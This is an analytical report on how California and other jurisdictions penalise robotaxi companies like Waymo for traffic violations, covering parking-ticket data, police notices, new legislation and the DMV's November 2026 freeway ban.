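Waymo has said little specifically about fines. Its spokesperson, Julia Ilina, told Hussain that California regulators already watch the company closely and that its system "is designed to respect the rules of the road". In 2026, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted the Legislature to let the DMV's new rules take effect before adding to them, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* (2026).

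Waymo has been more forthcoming about parking tickets. When reporters asked about its tickets in Austin, Texas, a spokesperson said, "We do not expect different treatment", according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. If Waymo accepts parking fines, it would have some trouble explaining why it should not also pay fines for moving violations.

Ting's other argument was that engineers and regulators need data more than the state needs the money. That is a good reason to have the notice but a weak reason to leave out the fine. A ticket records the same date, place and violation as a notice, and the DMV could demand the same recordings after either. The April 2024 version of the bill combined a citation with a duty to fix the fault. A fine might make a company more guarded about what it tells the DMV, but the risk to its permit already gives it a stronger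 reason to be guarded.

### How a fine compares with losing the permit

A rough calculation can test the claim that permit action costs more than any fine. The Assembly paper puts Waymo's California service at more than a million passenger trips a month. If each trip brings in $20, a figure assumed here for illustration, Waymo earns about $20 million a month in the state, or $670,000 a day. A one-day suspension would then cost it as much in lost fares as nearly 1,400 red-light tickets, and a month's suspension as much as 41,000.

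A suspension doesn't have to be very likely for the threat of it to matter. On these figures, a 1-in-41,000 chance of a month's suspension has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $486. If Waymo believed that one notice in 10,000 would lead to a month's suspension, each notice would have an expected cost of $2,000, about four times the fine.

This favours the DMV's side as long as the chance is not zero. It may be close to zero for violations that are frequent and irritating but not very dangerous, because the DMV would struggle to call them an unreasonable risk. A notice for one of these may have no consequence, while a fine would have at least a small one.

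A fleet with the record of careful human drivers would receive more than 90 notices a year over Waymo's California mileage. At $486 each, the fines would total about $45,000 a year, which supports Ting's view that an ordinary ticket would be a cost of doing business. At $10,000 each, they would total more than $900,000, still only about 0.4% of the assumed yearly fares.

The cost of each fault may matter more than the total, though, because it could affect which faults engineers fix first. With a fine of $10,000, a mapping error that produced 50 illegal turns would cost the company $500,000, and correcting it would probably cost less. The company would then have a financial reason to fix a dull but common error that no regulator would suspend a permit over.

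### What San Francisco's parking tickets show

Waymo already pays parking fines in large numbers. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) is the original report, based on data obtained from SFMTA. It counts 4,178 tickets in 2025 and 4,131 more by July 17, 2026. Fines for the 8,309 tickets came to $957,008, or about $115 each.

Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totaling $65,065. heise's *Waymo*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the city issued 1.2 million parking tickets that year, worth almost $119 million, so Waymo received about one in every 2,000.

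The fleet grew quickly over the same period, so tickets per car is a more useful measure than total tickets. heise puts the San Francisco fleet at about 300 in 2024. Gazetteer SF puts the Bay Area fleet at more than 800 in August 2025 and more than 1,200 in 2026.

| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week | Approximate fleet | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 | 300 | 2.0 |
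| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | 800 | 5.2 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 4,131 | 145 | 1,200 | 6.3 |

Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer and fierce critic of Waymo, calculated the same last two rates independently of the company. He treats the rise from 5.2 to 6.3 as evidence that the cars are not learning (Ottenheimer 2026, *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*). The data are too rough to support that conclusion. The fleet was growing throughout 2025, and if it averaged 650 cars over the year instead of 800, the rate for 2025 was already 6.4. Some of the cars also work outside San Francisco, where they can't get a San Francisco ticket.

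The increase since 2024 is much harder to explain away, because each car now gets about three times as many tickets. Part of the increase could come from cars making more pickups or parking officers being more attentive, and a count of tickets per trip would help to separate these causes. But there is no sign in these figures that $957,008 in fines made the cars park better.

The fines are also small for the company. At the 2026 rate, Waymo pays about $2 per car per day, less than a garage near Fisherman's Wharf would charge, as Ottenheimer points out. That is roughly $73,000 a month, compared with assumed California fares of $20 million. Safety researcher Phil Koopman said that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo", according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026).

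The addresses where Waymo's cars were ticketed are better evidence about deterrence than the total number of tickets. The cars got 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, about one a day for a year and a half, and 369 at 150 Beach Street, both near Fisherman's Wharf. They got another 288 along Drumm Street in the Financial District. Together these places account for 15% of the tickets. Waymo knows where they are, and programming its cars to stop elsewhere should be far easier than training them to handle an unfamiliar junction. At $115 a ticket, the North Point Street tickets have cost the company about $66,000, which it may be willing to pay to keep stopping near Pier 39.

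Herger (2026) offers a more sympathetic explanation in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, arguing that legal kerb space is so scarce in San Francisco that a robotaxi often can't stop lawfully anywhere near its passenger. Waymo says most violations come after a drop-off, when the alternatives are a busy road or a spot far from where the rider wants to go (The Washington Times, 2025). This is probably true of many tickets. It also means that Waymo's cars break the rule for its customers' convenience, which a larger fine might discourage.

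The most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in "stands", spaces reserved for buses and certain other vehicles. Blocking traffic and blocking bike lanes were also among the most common. Waymo told Electrek that it is working on the problem with SFMTA's fleet programme.

Fines for moving violations would not necessarily fail too. A robotaxi company gains something each time a car stops in a bus space, but it gains very little when a car runs a red light, and it risks a crash, a lawsuit and losing its permit. A fine for running red lights might still add little, but only because the company already wants to prevent those violations. The parking figures are most relevant to moving violations that save time or please passengers, such as a quick illegal turn to reach a pickup.

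Waymo's parking violations in Austin also tend to repeat, though the record there is much smaller. The company had 83 parking citations in the city, with fines of $9,325, and Carscoops reports that 64 of them involved tow-away zones. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* calls this a fault in the system, since one bad rule about where to stop affects every car. A shortage of good places to stop could equally explain the pattern. Either way, it came to light because the city had issued tickets and kept records of them.

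In San Francisco, too, reporters could count the tickets, add up the fines and list the worst addresses because parking tickets leave a record at a public agency. Fines for moving violations would probably also create a public record, which may be a better argument for them than the money.

### Why licence points don't work for a fleet

The licence-point limits for human drivers would be hard to apply to companies, because Waymo's California fleet drives as far in five hours as an ordinary person does in a year. Counting points against each car separately would not help, because suspending the cited car would leave all the others on the road with the same fault.

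Violations per million miles would be a fairer measure, but the DMV would have to choose the threshold carefully. A driver with four one-point violations in 12,000 miles has a rate of 333 per million miles. The table applies the rates from this and some other human driving records to a fleet that drives 22 million miles.

| Human record, at 12,000 miles a year | Violations per million miles | The same rate for the fleet, per year |
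|---|---|---|
| Four a year (suspension) | 333 | About 7,300 |
| Two a year (warning letter) | 167 | About 3,700 |
| One a year | 83 | About 1,800 |
| One every 20 years | 4.2 | About 92 |

The first row shows that the DMV could not simply convert its existing threshold for use with fleets. Four violations would be far too strict a limit for a whole fleet, but the equivalent rate would be far too lenient, because Waymo's cars could collect some 7,300 notices a year, or 20 a day, before anyone suspended the permit. The points system exists to catch the worst human drivers, and the public reasonably expects a robotaxi to drive better than them. A rate near the bottom row would be a more sensible point at which to start questioning a company.

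A regulator comparing robotaxis with human drivers would have to count violations the same way for both. Police see only a small share of violations, so comparing notices with tickets is fair only if officers are about as likely to report a robotaxi as to ticket a person. They might report robotaxis less often because the form is new and brings in no fine, or more often because robotaxis are conspicuous. If the DMV instead asked a company to search its logs for every violation, the company's rate would look much worse than any human's, because nobody logs every rolling stop a person makes.

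The rate is also less reliable for small fleets, because chance affects it more. A company that gets two notices in a year while driving 500,000 miles has a rate of 4 per million, but its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14. For a fleet with 92 notices in 22 million miles, the plausible range is only about 3.4 to 5.1. The DMV could therefore use the rate to judge Waymo within a year but would have to look at a small company's incidents one by one.

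The rate also gives an illegal U-turn on an empty street the same weight as a near miss with a pedestrian. The DMV could calculate separate rates for violations that officers marked for priority review. It could also compare the months before and after a software update, which would help show whether the company had fixed the fault.

### Cameras that ticket the owner

California can fine the owner of a driverless car for a moving violation if a camera, rather than a police officer, detects it.

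AB 645 allows speed cameras and penalties against a car's registered owner, so it should not matter whether the car has a driver. The law covers Los Angeles, San Jose, Oakland, Glendale, Long Beach and San Francisco until January 1, 2032, according to Jennifer McGrath's *SB 720 Automated traffic enforcement system programs*.

Under California's older law, a red-light camera ticket is a criminal matter that costs nearly $500 and adds a point to the driver's record, and the city has to identify the driver from a photograph. A robotaxi has no driver to photograph. SB 720, which Governor Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, lets cities choose a second system in which the registered owner gets a civil penalty and nobody gets a point. Cities can still use the older system, according to Walk SF's *Governor Newsom signs the red light camera bill SB 720* (2025).

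The new penalties start at $100 and rise to $200, $350 and then $500 for repeated violations, according to *Californias Red Light Camera Law Flyer* (2026), from the camera vendor Verra Mobility. These steps suit a family with one car, but their effect on a robotaxi company depends on whether violations are counted by owner or by car. The company would pay $500 for nearly every violation if they are counted by owner, and mostly $100 if they are counted by car.

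The consequence of a driverless car running a red light now depends on how the violation is detected. The company can face a penalty of $100 or more if a camera operating under SB 720 records it, but probably no penalty if the camera operates under the older law. A police officer can send a notice, which costs the company nothing but reaches the DMV. A camera penalty doesn't automatically reach the DMV, because a notice requires an officer to observe the violation.

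SB 720 also weakens the claim that traffic penalties need a licensed human. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 720*, almost all other states with red-light cameras already treat red-light camera violations as civil, and California has done the same for speed cameras, tolls and cameras that catch cars parked in bus and bike lanes. The Legislature could have used this model for violations that police see.

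### SB 1246 and the fines for blocking emergencies

The Legislature returned to financial penalties in 2026 with SB 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese of San Jose. The bill deals with cars that block the road and the people who are supposed to move them, rather than with bad driving. It became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

The March version was much tougher than the law Newsom signed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) lists the original penalties, and SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the final ones.

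| What the company did | March 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| A drivable car blocked the road for more than 5 minutes | $1,000 | Dropped |
| A car blocked the road for more than 30 minutes | $5,000 | Dropped as a general rule |
| A car obstructed an emergency operation | $10,000 | Up to $10,000, if it lasts more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician |
| The company broke the bill's other rules, such as those on remote staff | $5,000 for several of them | Up to $5,000 |

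The March version also made three violations grounds for suspending or changing a company's permit, including by cutting its fleet. That is close to the "three strikes" rule that Ting had declined to write in 2024. The official digest of the final law does not mention the March provision.

In June, the California Assembly Transportation Committee explained why it wanted to cut back the bill, whose March text had required a technician on the scene within ten minutes. The committee thought companies would be bound to miss any fixed limit in places like Los Angeles, where drivers lose an average of 87 hours a year to congestion. It also called the $1,000 penalty after five minutes unrealistic in any urban area, but it still wanted companies to pay when a stalled car held up a real emergency.

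The opponents, including the AV companies and most of their trade groups, warned that enforcement would vary from place to place because cities and counties would collect the penalties. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to the early version's fixed staffing ratios and response times, arguing that they had little to do with how well a service performs. The Legislature removed both requirements.

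SB 1246 also had different supporters from AB 1777, on which no police organisation had registered a position. The California Association of Highway Patrolmen and the California Police Chiefs Association backed SB 1246, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

A city attorney or county counsel has to sue to collect a penalty, which is slower than writing a ticket, and a city may not think a single $5,000 violation is worth suing over. But the law shows that the state can make an AV company pay without going through traffic court, the route the Judicial Council objected to in 2024. The law still contains no penalty for a robotaxi that runs a red light.

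Prosecutors may already have another way to penalise robotaxi companies. The California Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) notes that robotaxi services are charter-party carriers, the legal category for hired passenger transport. Violating the law governing these carriers, or a CPUC order, is a misdemeanour with a fine of $1,000 to $5,000. City and district attorneys can also bring cases over "any law" that a carrier breaks in connection with carrying passengers. A prosecutor might argue that this includes the Vehicle Code when a robotaxi has a rider on board. That would be an ambitious argument over a single red-light violation, and it would not cover an empty car on its way to a pickup.

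In July 2026, San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan was also working on a city fee for AVs that impede emergency crews or cause a false emergency report, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Chan called it a "cost recovery fee", which suggests it would recover the city's costs from the incident without adding a penalty. The city attorney was still drafting it.

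In 2024, the year he signed AB 1777, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have produced more information without any fine. AB 3061, by Matt Haney, would have required manufacturers to report every traffic violation to the DMV, along with collisions and disengagements. Without that requirement, the DMV depends on police happening to see a violation.

### Arizona, Texas and Florida

Hussain writes that California's approach is gentler than that of Arizona and Texas, where officers can cite the registered owner of an empty car. The statutes differ slightly from this description, in ways that affect who would get the ticket.

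Arizona's 2021 AV law, HB 2813, requires a company to give the state a written statement before it runs cars without a driver. In the statement, the company acknowledges that its cars can obey traffic law and that whoever submitted the statement may get a traffic citation if the cars don't. The company thus agrees in advance to be the defendant, and it faces the ordinary penalty for the violation.

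Arizona police already had the legal power to ticket driverless cars, which California police complained they lacked, but they did not always use it. In June 2024, an officer in Phoenix stopped a Waymo that had driven into the oncoming lanes, then let it go without a ticket. The officer still had to work out how to ticket a company from the side of the road, whereas California's rules specify where to leave the form.

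Since 2017, the Texas Transportation Code has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. That owner will usually be the company in the case of a robotaxi, but could be the buyer if the car is privately owned. This seems worse than California's rule of directing enforcement at the manufacturer, because the buyer has no control over the software.

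Texas at first relied on tickets, but lawmakers evidently came to think that these were not enough. In 2025 they passed SB 2807, which requires a company to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service and lets the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles suspend or restrict that authorisation. California has required permits from the start but has never added tickets.

Florida's law treats the automated driving system as the operator when it is engaged. This makes clear that the passenger is not driving, but software can't pay a fine, so an officer who wanted to penalise the company would have to rely on another rule that makes the owner responsible.

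### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a driverless car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, to provide "technical supervision" by a natural person. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes and can switch the system off, but does not have to watch the car constantly and is not its driver.

Germany's act gives separate duties to the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer, and authorities can fine those who neglect them. A red-light violation would not by itself prove that any of them had neglected a duty. The car might have misread the light even though the keeper had maintained the car properly and the supervisor had no warning. Germany would then have much the same difficulty as California, and would have to rely on its power over the vehicle's operating permit.

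The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to giving both sides of the California dispute what they want. Every self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge inside the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives.

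If such a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the regulator can order the company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company must also share data with the regulator. Parliament left the size of the fines to later regulations, so that the amounts could be set for companies rather than copied from those for individual drivers. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, and until then nobody can know whether regulators will impose fines or, like the DMV, rarely use their powers.

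## July to December 2026: the rules in use

### How many notices police have issued

Police have been able to issue notices since July 1, 2026, but by early December no public count had appeared from the DMV, which receives the notices, or from the agencies best placed to write them: the California Highway Patrol and the police in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Bruno. Without a count or copies of the forms, outsiders don't know which violations officers have alleged or how the companies have responded.

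Officers may still have issued many notices. The California DMV lists the notices among the data it collects on AVs, along with miles travelled, crashes and immobilizations. It should therefore be able to calculate each company's notices per million miles, but it doesn't have to publish the result.

At its earlier pace of about 22 million miles a year, Waymo would have driven roughly 9 million miles in California from July to November, and probably more because its fleet has grown. Human drivers who each got one ticket every 20 years would get roughly 40 tickets over that distance. If the DMV has received only three notices about Waymo's cars, the most likely explanation is that officers aren't using the form. Several hundred notices would suggest that the cars break the law more often than careful drivers do, or that police report robotaxis more readily than they ticket humans.

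Test cars would probably add few notices. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV, but officers may ticket the safety driver instead, if there is one.

*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo that drove through San Francisco on November 10 with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield. It was not clear where the car had got the ticket. The incident illustrates one weakness of a paper notice of noncompliance, which could also travel around with the car if left with the registration papers, where passers-by would not see it.

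### The federal letter of July 8

A week after the notice became available, the federal road safety agency wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders over the previous several months (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. San Francisco's fire department had been describing the same problem since 2023.

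The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, signed the letter but gave no dates, places, numbers or company names, so readers cannot check the pattern or tell how much of it occurred in California. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) said the letter was clearly directed at Waymo, which was then running driverless cars in 11 US cities.

Morrison called the failures a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a system that performs inadequately even though no part has broken. Morrison also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", which makes it harder for a company to blame each incident on unusual circumstances.

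The letter's demands were much milder than its language. Morrison told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. Morrison did not ask for a written plan, set a test for the cars to pass or give a deadline for improvement, but warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns. According to Axios, the agency often opens a safety investigation over similar problems but had not done so in this case.

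Waymo declined to comment on the letter. Amy Witherite, whose law firm was among those calling for more accountability from the company, said Waymo calls every bad night an isolated incident and that at some point a pattern becomes "a track record". Neither NHTSA nor the companies appear to have published what they discussed at the July meetings.

Morrison also pointed out that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews can be fined and even jailed. California will not have a comparable penalty for AV companies until SB 1246 takes effect in July 2028. Until then, an officer who sees a robotaxi fail to give way to an ambulance can only issue a notice.

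### Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones

The DMV's biggest intervention since the new rules began involved freeway driving. Waymo started offering public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and by spring 2026 its cars were driving into lanes that road crews had closed.

EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) summarises the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA on June 17. Waymo found that its system could miss a construction zone, or focus on another hazard, and drive through the zone at freeway speed. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation self-driving systems, nearly the whole fleet, which Maxwell puts at about 4,000 cars in the autumn. Waymo's remedy was better software and additional operating procedures.

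| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 | A Waymo enters a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five more incidents in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven Waymos enter closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| Later in May | Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June 17 | Waymo files the recall report |
| Late July | Waymo begins returning to freeways |
| November 5 | Three Waymos enter a construction closure on Highway 101 |
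| November 6 | A Waymo tries to pass highway patrol cars on I-280 |
| November 11 | The DMV's freeway order takes effect |
| November 17 | The order becomes public, and Waymo says it has restricted freeway driving in its other markets |

California police could not have issued a notice for any of the spring incidents. Six happened in Arizona, and the seven cars in the Bay Area went through the closure six weeks before the notice existed. NHTSA learned about all 13 through the recall report. A fault in a national fleet can first appear in a state whose police do not report to the California DMV.

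The pause lasted about two months. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on July 29. According to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, Waymo had updated its software to handle freeway construction zones better, including with "advanced scene recognition". The cars were in a construction zone again a little over three months later.

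### The incidents of November 5 and 6

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing. The DMV has not publicly explained how the cars got in or how it learned of the incident.

The incident the next day was less serious but much more famous. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on northbound I-280, using their patrol cars to slow and hold traffic while somebody cleared debris from the road. A driverless Waymo reached the front of the queue near John Daly Boulevard and tried to get past. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes it edging towards a gap between the patrol cars and hesitating, until an officer swerved into it. The Waymo then dropped back and waited with the other traffic. By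 November 17, a video filmed from the front row of traffic had more than 3.3 million views.

Accounts of the video differ on how aggressively the car drove. Barmann writes that it tried "blasting past" two patrol cars in the fast lane. Maxwell writes that it came dangerously close to one of them and put on its turn signal to overtake. Potter's milder version fits what the highway patrol told NBC Bay Area, although the patrol confirmed that several officers had to manoeuvre their cars to block the Waymo.

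This should have been an easy case for a notice. Several peace officers watched the car at close range, and its attempt to squeeze past them while somebody was clearing the road ahead would probably have met the low threshold for priority review. Yet Potter points out that no citation was reported, and the highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

That statement is fairly good evidence that no officer sent a notice. The officers do not seem to have pulled the Waymo over separately, so the rules would have required them to send copies of any notice to the company and the DMV within 72 hours, by November 9. The highway patrol had not commented publicly when Maxwell wrote on November 11, so its statement probably came after that deadline. The press office might not have counted a mailed form as contact, or might not have known about one, but a notice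 would have been an obvious thing to mention when reporters asked.

The officers may have had innocent reasons for not filling out the form. They were busy holding back freeway traffic, and they may never have used the form before. They may also have decided that the car had not completed a violation, because it fell back into line. But officers are unlikely to report many rolling stops if they didn't report a robotaxi that they had to block with their own cars.

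### The freeway order

On November 11, six days after the incident near Burlingame, the DMV barred Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The order became public on November 17, when DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman confirmed it to reporters.

Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. He did not cite a section of the rules, but the DMV almost certainly relied on sections 228.22 and 228.24, which cover operational restrictions and imminent hazards.

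Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added the restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. The rest of the permit remains in force, and Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets. In 2023, the DMV had no power to restrict Cruise in this way.

The order covers only driverless cars, and Waymo says it will keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

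The DMV doesn't have to wait for an injury to find an "imminent hazard". No one was hurt in any of the incidents it cited, but a car that drives into a closed lane at freeway speed could easily kill a road worker. The DMV's case is stronger because Waymo had already recalled the software, corrected it and gone back to the freeways when three cars made the same kind of mistake on the same day. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Groveman stressed that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

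It is unclear who imposed those earlier restrictions. EconoTimes reports that Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving after the spring incidents, and Barmann also treats the May pause as voluntary. If so, the November order appears to be the first operational restriction the DMV has imposed under the 2026 rules.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept when seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May and three did so on one day in November. The company also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if the figure is right, it is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the DMV was asking about the minority of those miles driven near road crews.

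Waymo did not publicly contest the order. It said it was working "diligently and responsibly" with the DMV to resume freeway driving, and it also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo had offered these rides in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives the total number of areas Waymo serves as 13, while other reports put it at 15.

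Passengers in San Francisco can no longer take a Waymo to the airport. The service began in January and had already stopped once, during the pause in May. Elsewhere, riders have slower routes.

### What Waymo has to do to return

The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. The DMV's stated reason for the order concerned only construction zones. The requirement on emergency scenes probably stems from the I-280 incident, which Groveman told KQED had contributed to the decision.

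The DMV has not said publicly what would count as proof. At a minimum, it could expect a simulation of the Burlingame closure, but that alone would have limited value, because Waymo presumably tested its summer update on the May closures before the cars went back. Supervised driving past many different work zones would be more convincing. The freeway tests with specialists on board could provide that evidence if Waymo records how often the specialists have to take over.

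The rules gave Waymo five days, until November 16, to request a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the DMV would have to hold the hearing by December 7. No report mentions a request, and Waymo's conciliatory statements suggest that it preferred to fix the software. As of November 18, according to EconoTimes, the DMV had announced no date for reconsidering the restriction, and Waymo had no date for restarting freeway rides. By early December, there was no sign that either had changed.

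### Whether police notices played a part

Groveman cited incidents to explain the order but did not mention notices. The earliest incident, on May 18, happened before police could issue notices, and the highway patrol apparently sent none over the traffic break on I-280.

In the remaining case, the closure near Burlingame, an officer who saw the three Waymos drive in could have issued a notice for each, and the forms, if marked as priority, might just have reached the DMV by November 11. The DMV could also have heard about it from the highway patrol, the crew or Waymo, and it could have taken the I-280 incident directly from the video.

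The DMV therefore probably acted on other information. It had promoted the notice in April as a major part of its new rules, so if a notice had prompted the order, the agency would have had good reason to say so. The DMV also didn't need a police form to learn about something this visible. Notices were likely to matter more for violations that nobody films, but there is still no public evidence about those cases.

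### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress could take some of these powers away from California. In July 2025, lawmakers proposed overriding state laws on autonomous commercial vehicles, according to Land Line's *Driverless vehicle dodges ticket* (2025). The legislation was still a proposal when the magazine reported on it that October and does not appear to have become law since.

Federal trucking rules generally define a commercial vehicle as one that weighs at least 10,001 pounds or is built to carry more than eight people for pay. If the proposal follows that definition, it would affect driverless trucks and larger buses but not Waymo's cars. California began accepting permit applications for heavy vehicles only in April 2026, so Congress could override the state's truck rules before many driverless trucks have operated under them.

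NHTSA's regulations already supersede Section 38750, but they cover how companies build vehicles, not traffic rules such as who must stop at a red light. Axios reports that the Trump administration is loosening its own AV rules to speed up deployment, so the administration may well support a broader override that also covers robotaxis.

A notice matters only because the DMV can act on the company's permit, so a federal law could make notices useless without mentioning the police. If Congress barred states from requiring permits, officers could still fill in form OL 325, but the DMV would have no permit to restrict. Ordinary traffic fines would be more likely to remain enforceable, because they punish breaches of the rules of the road, which the federal government has long left to the states.
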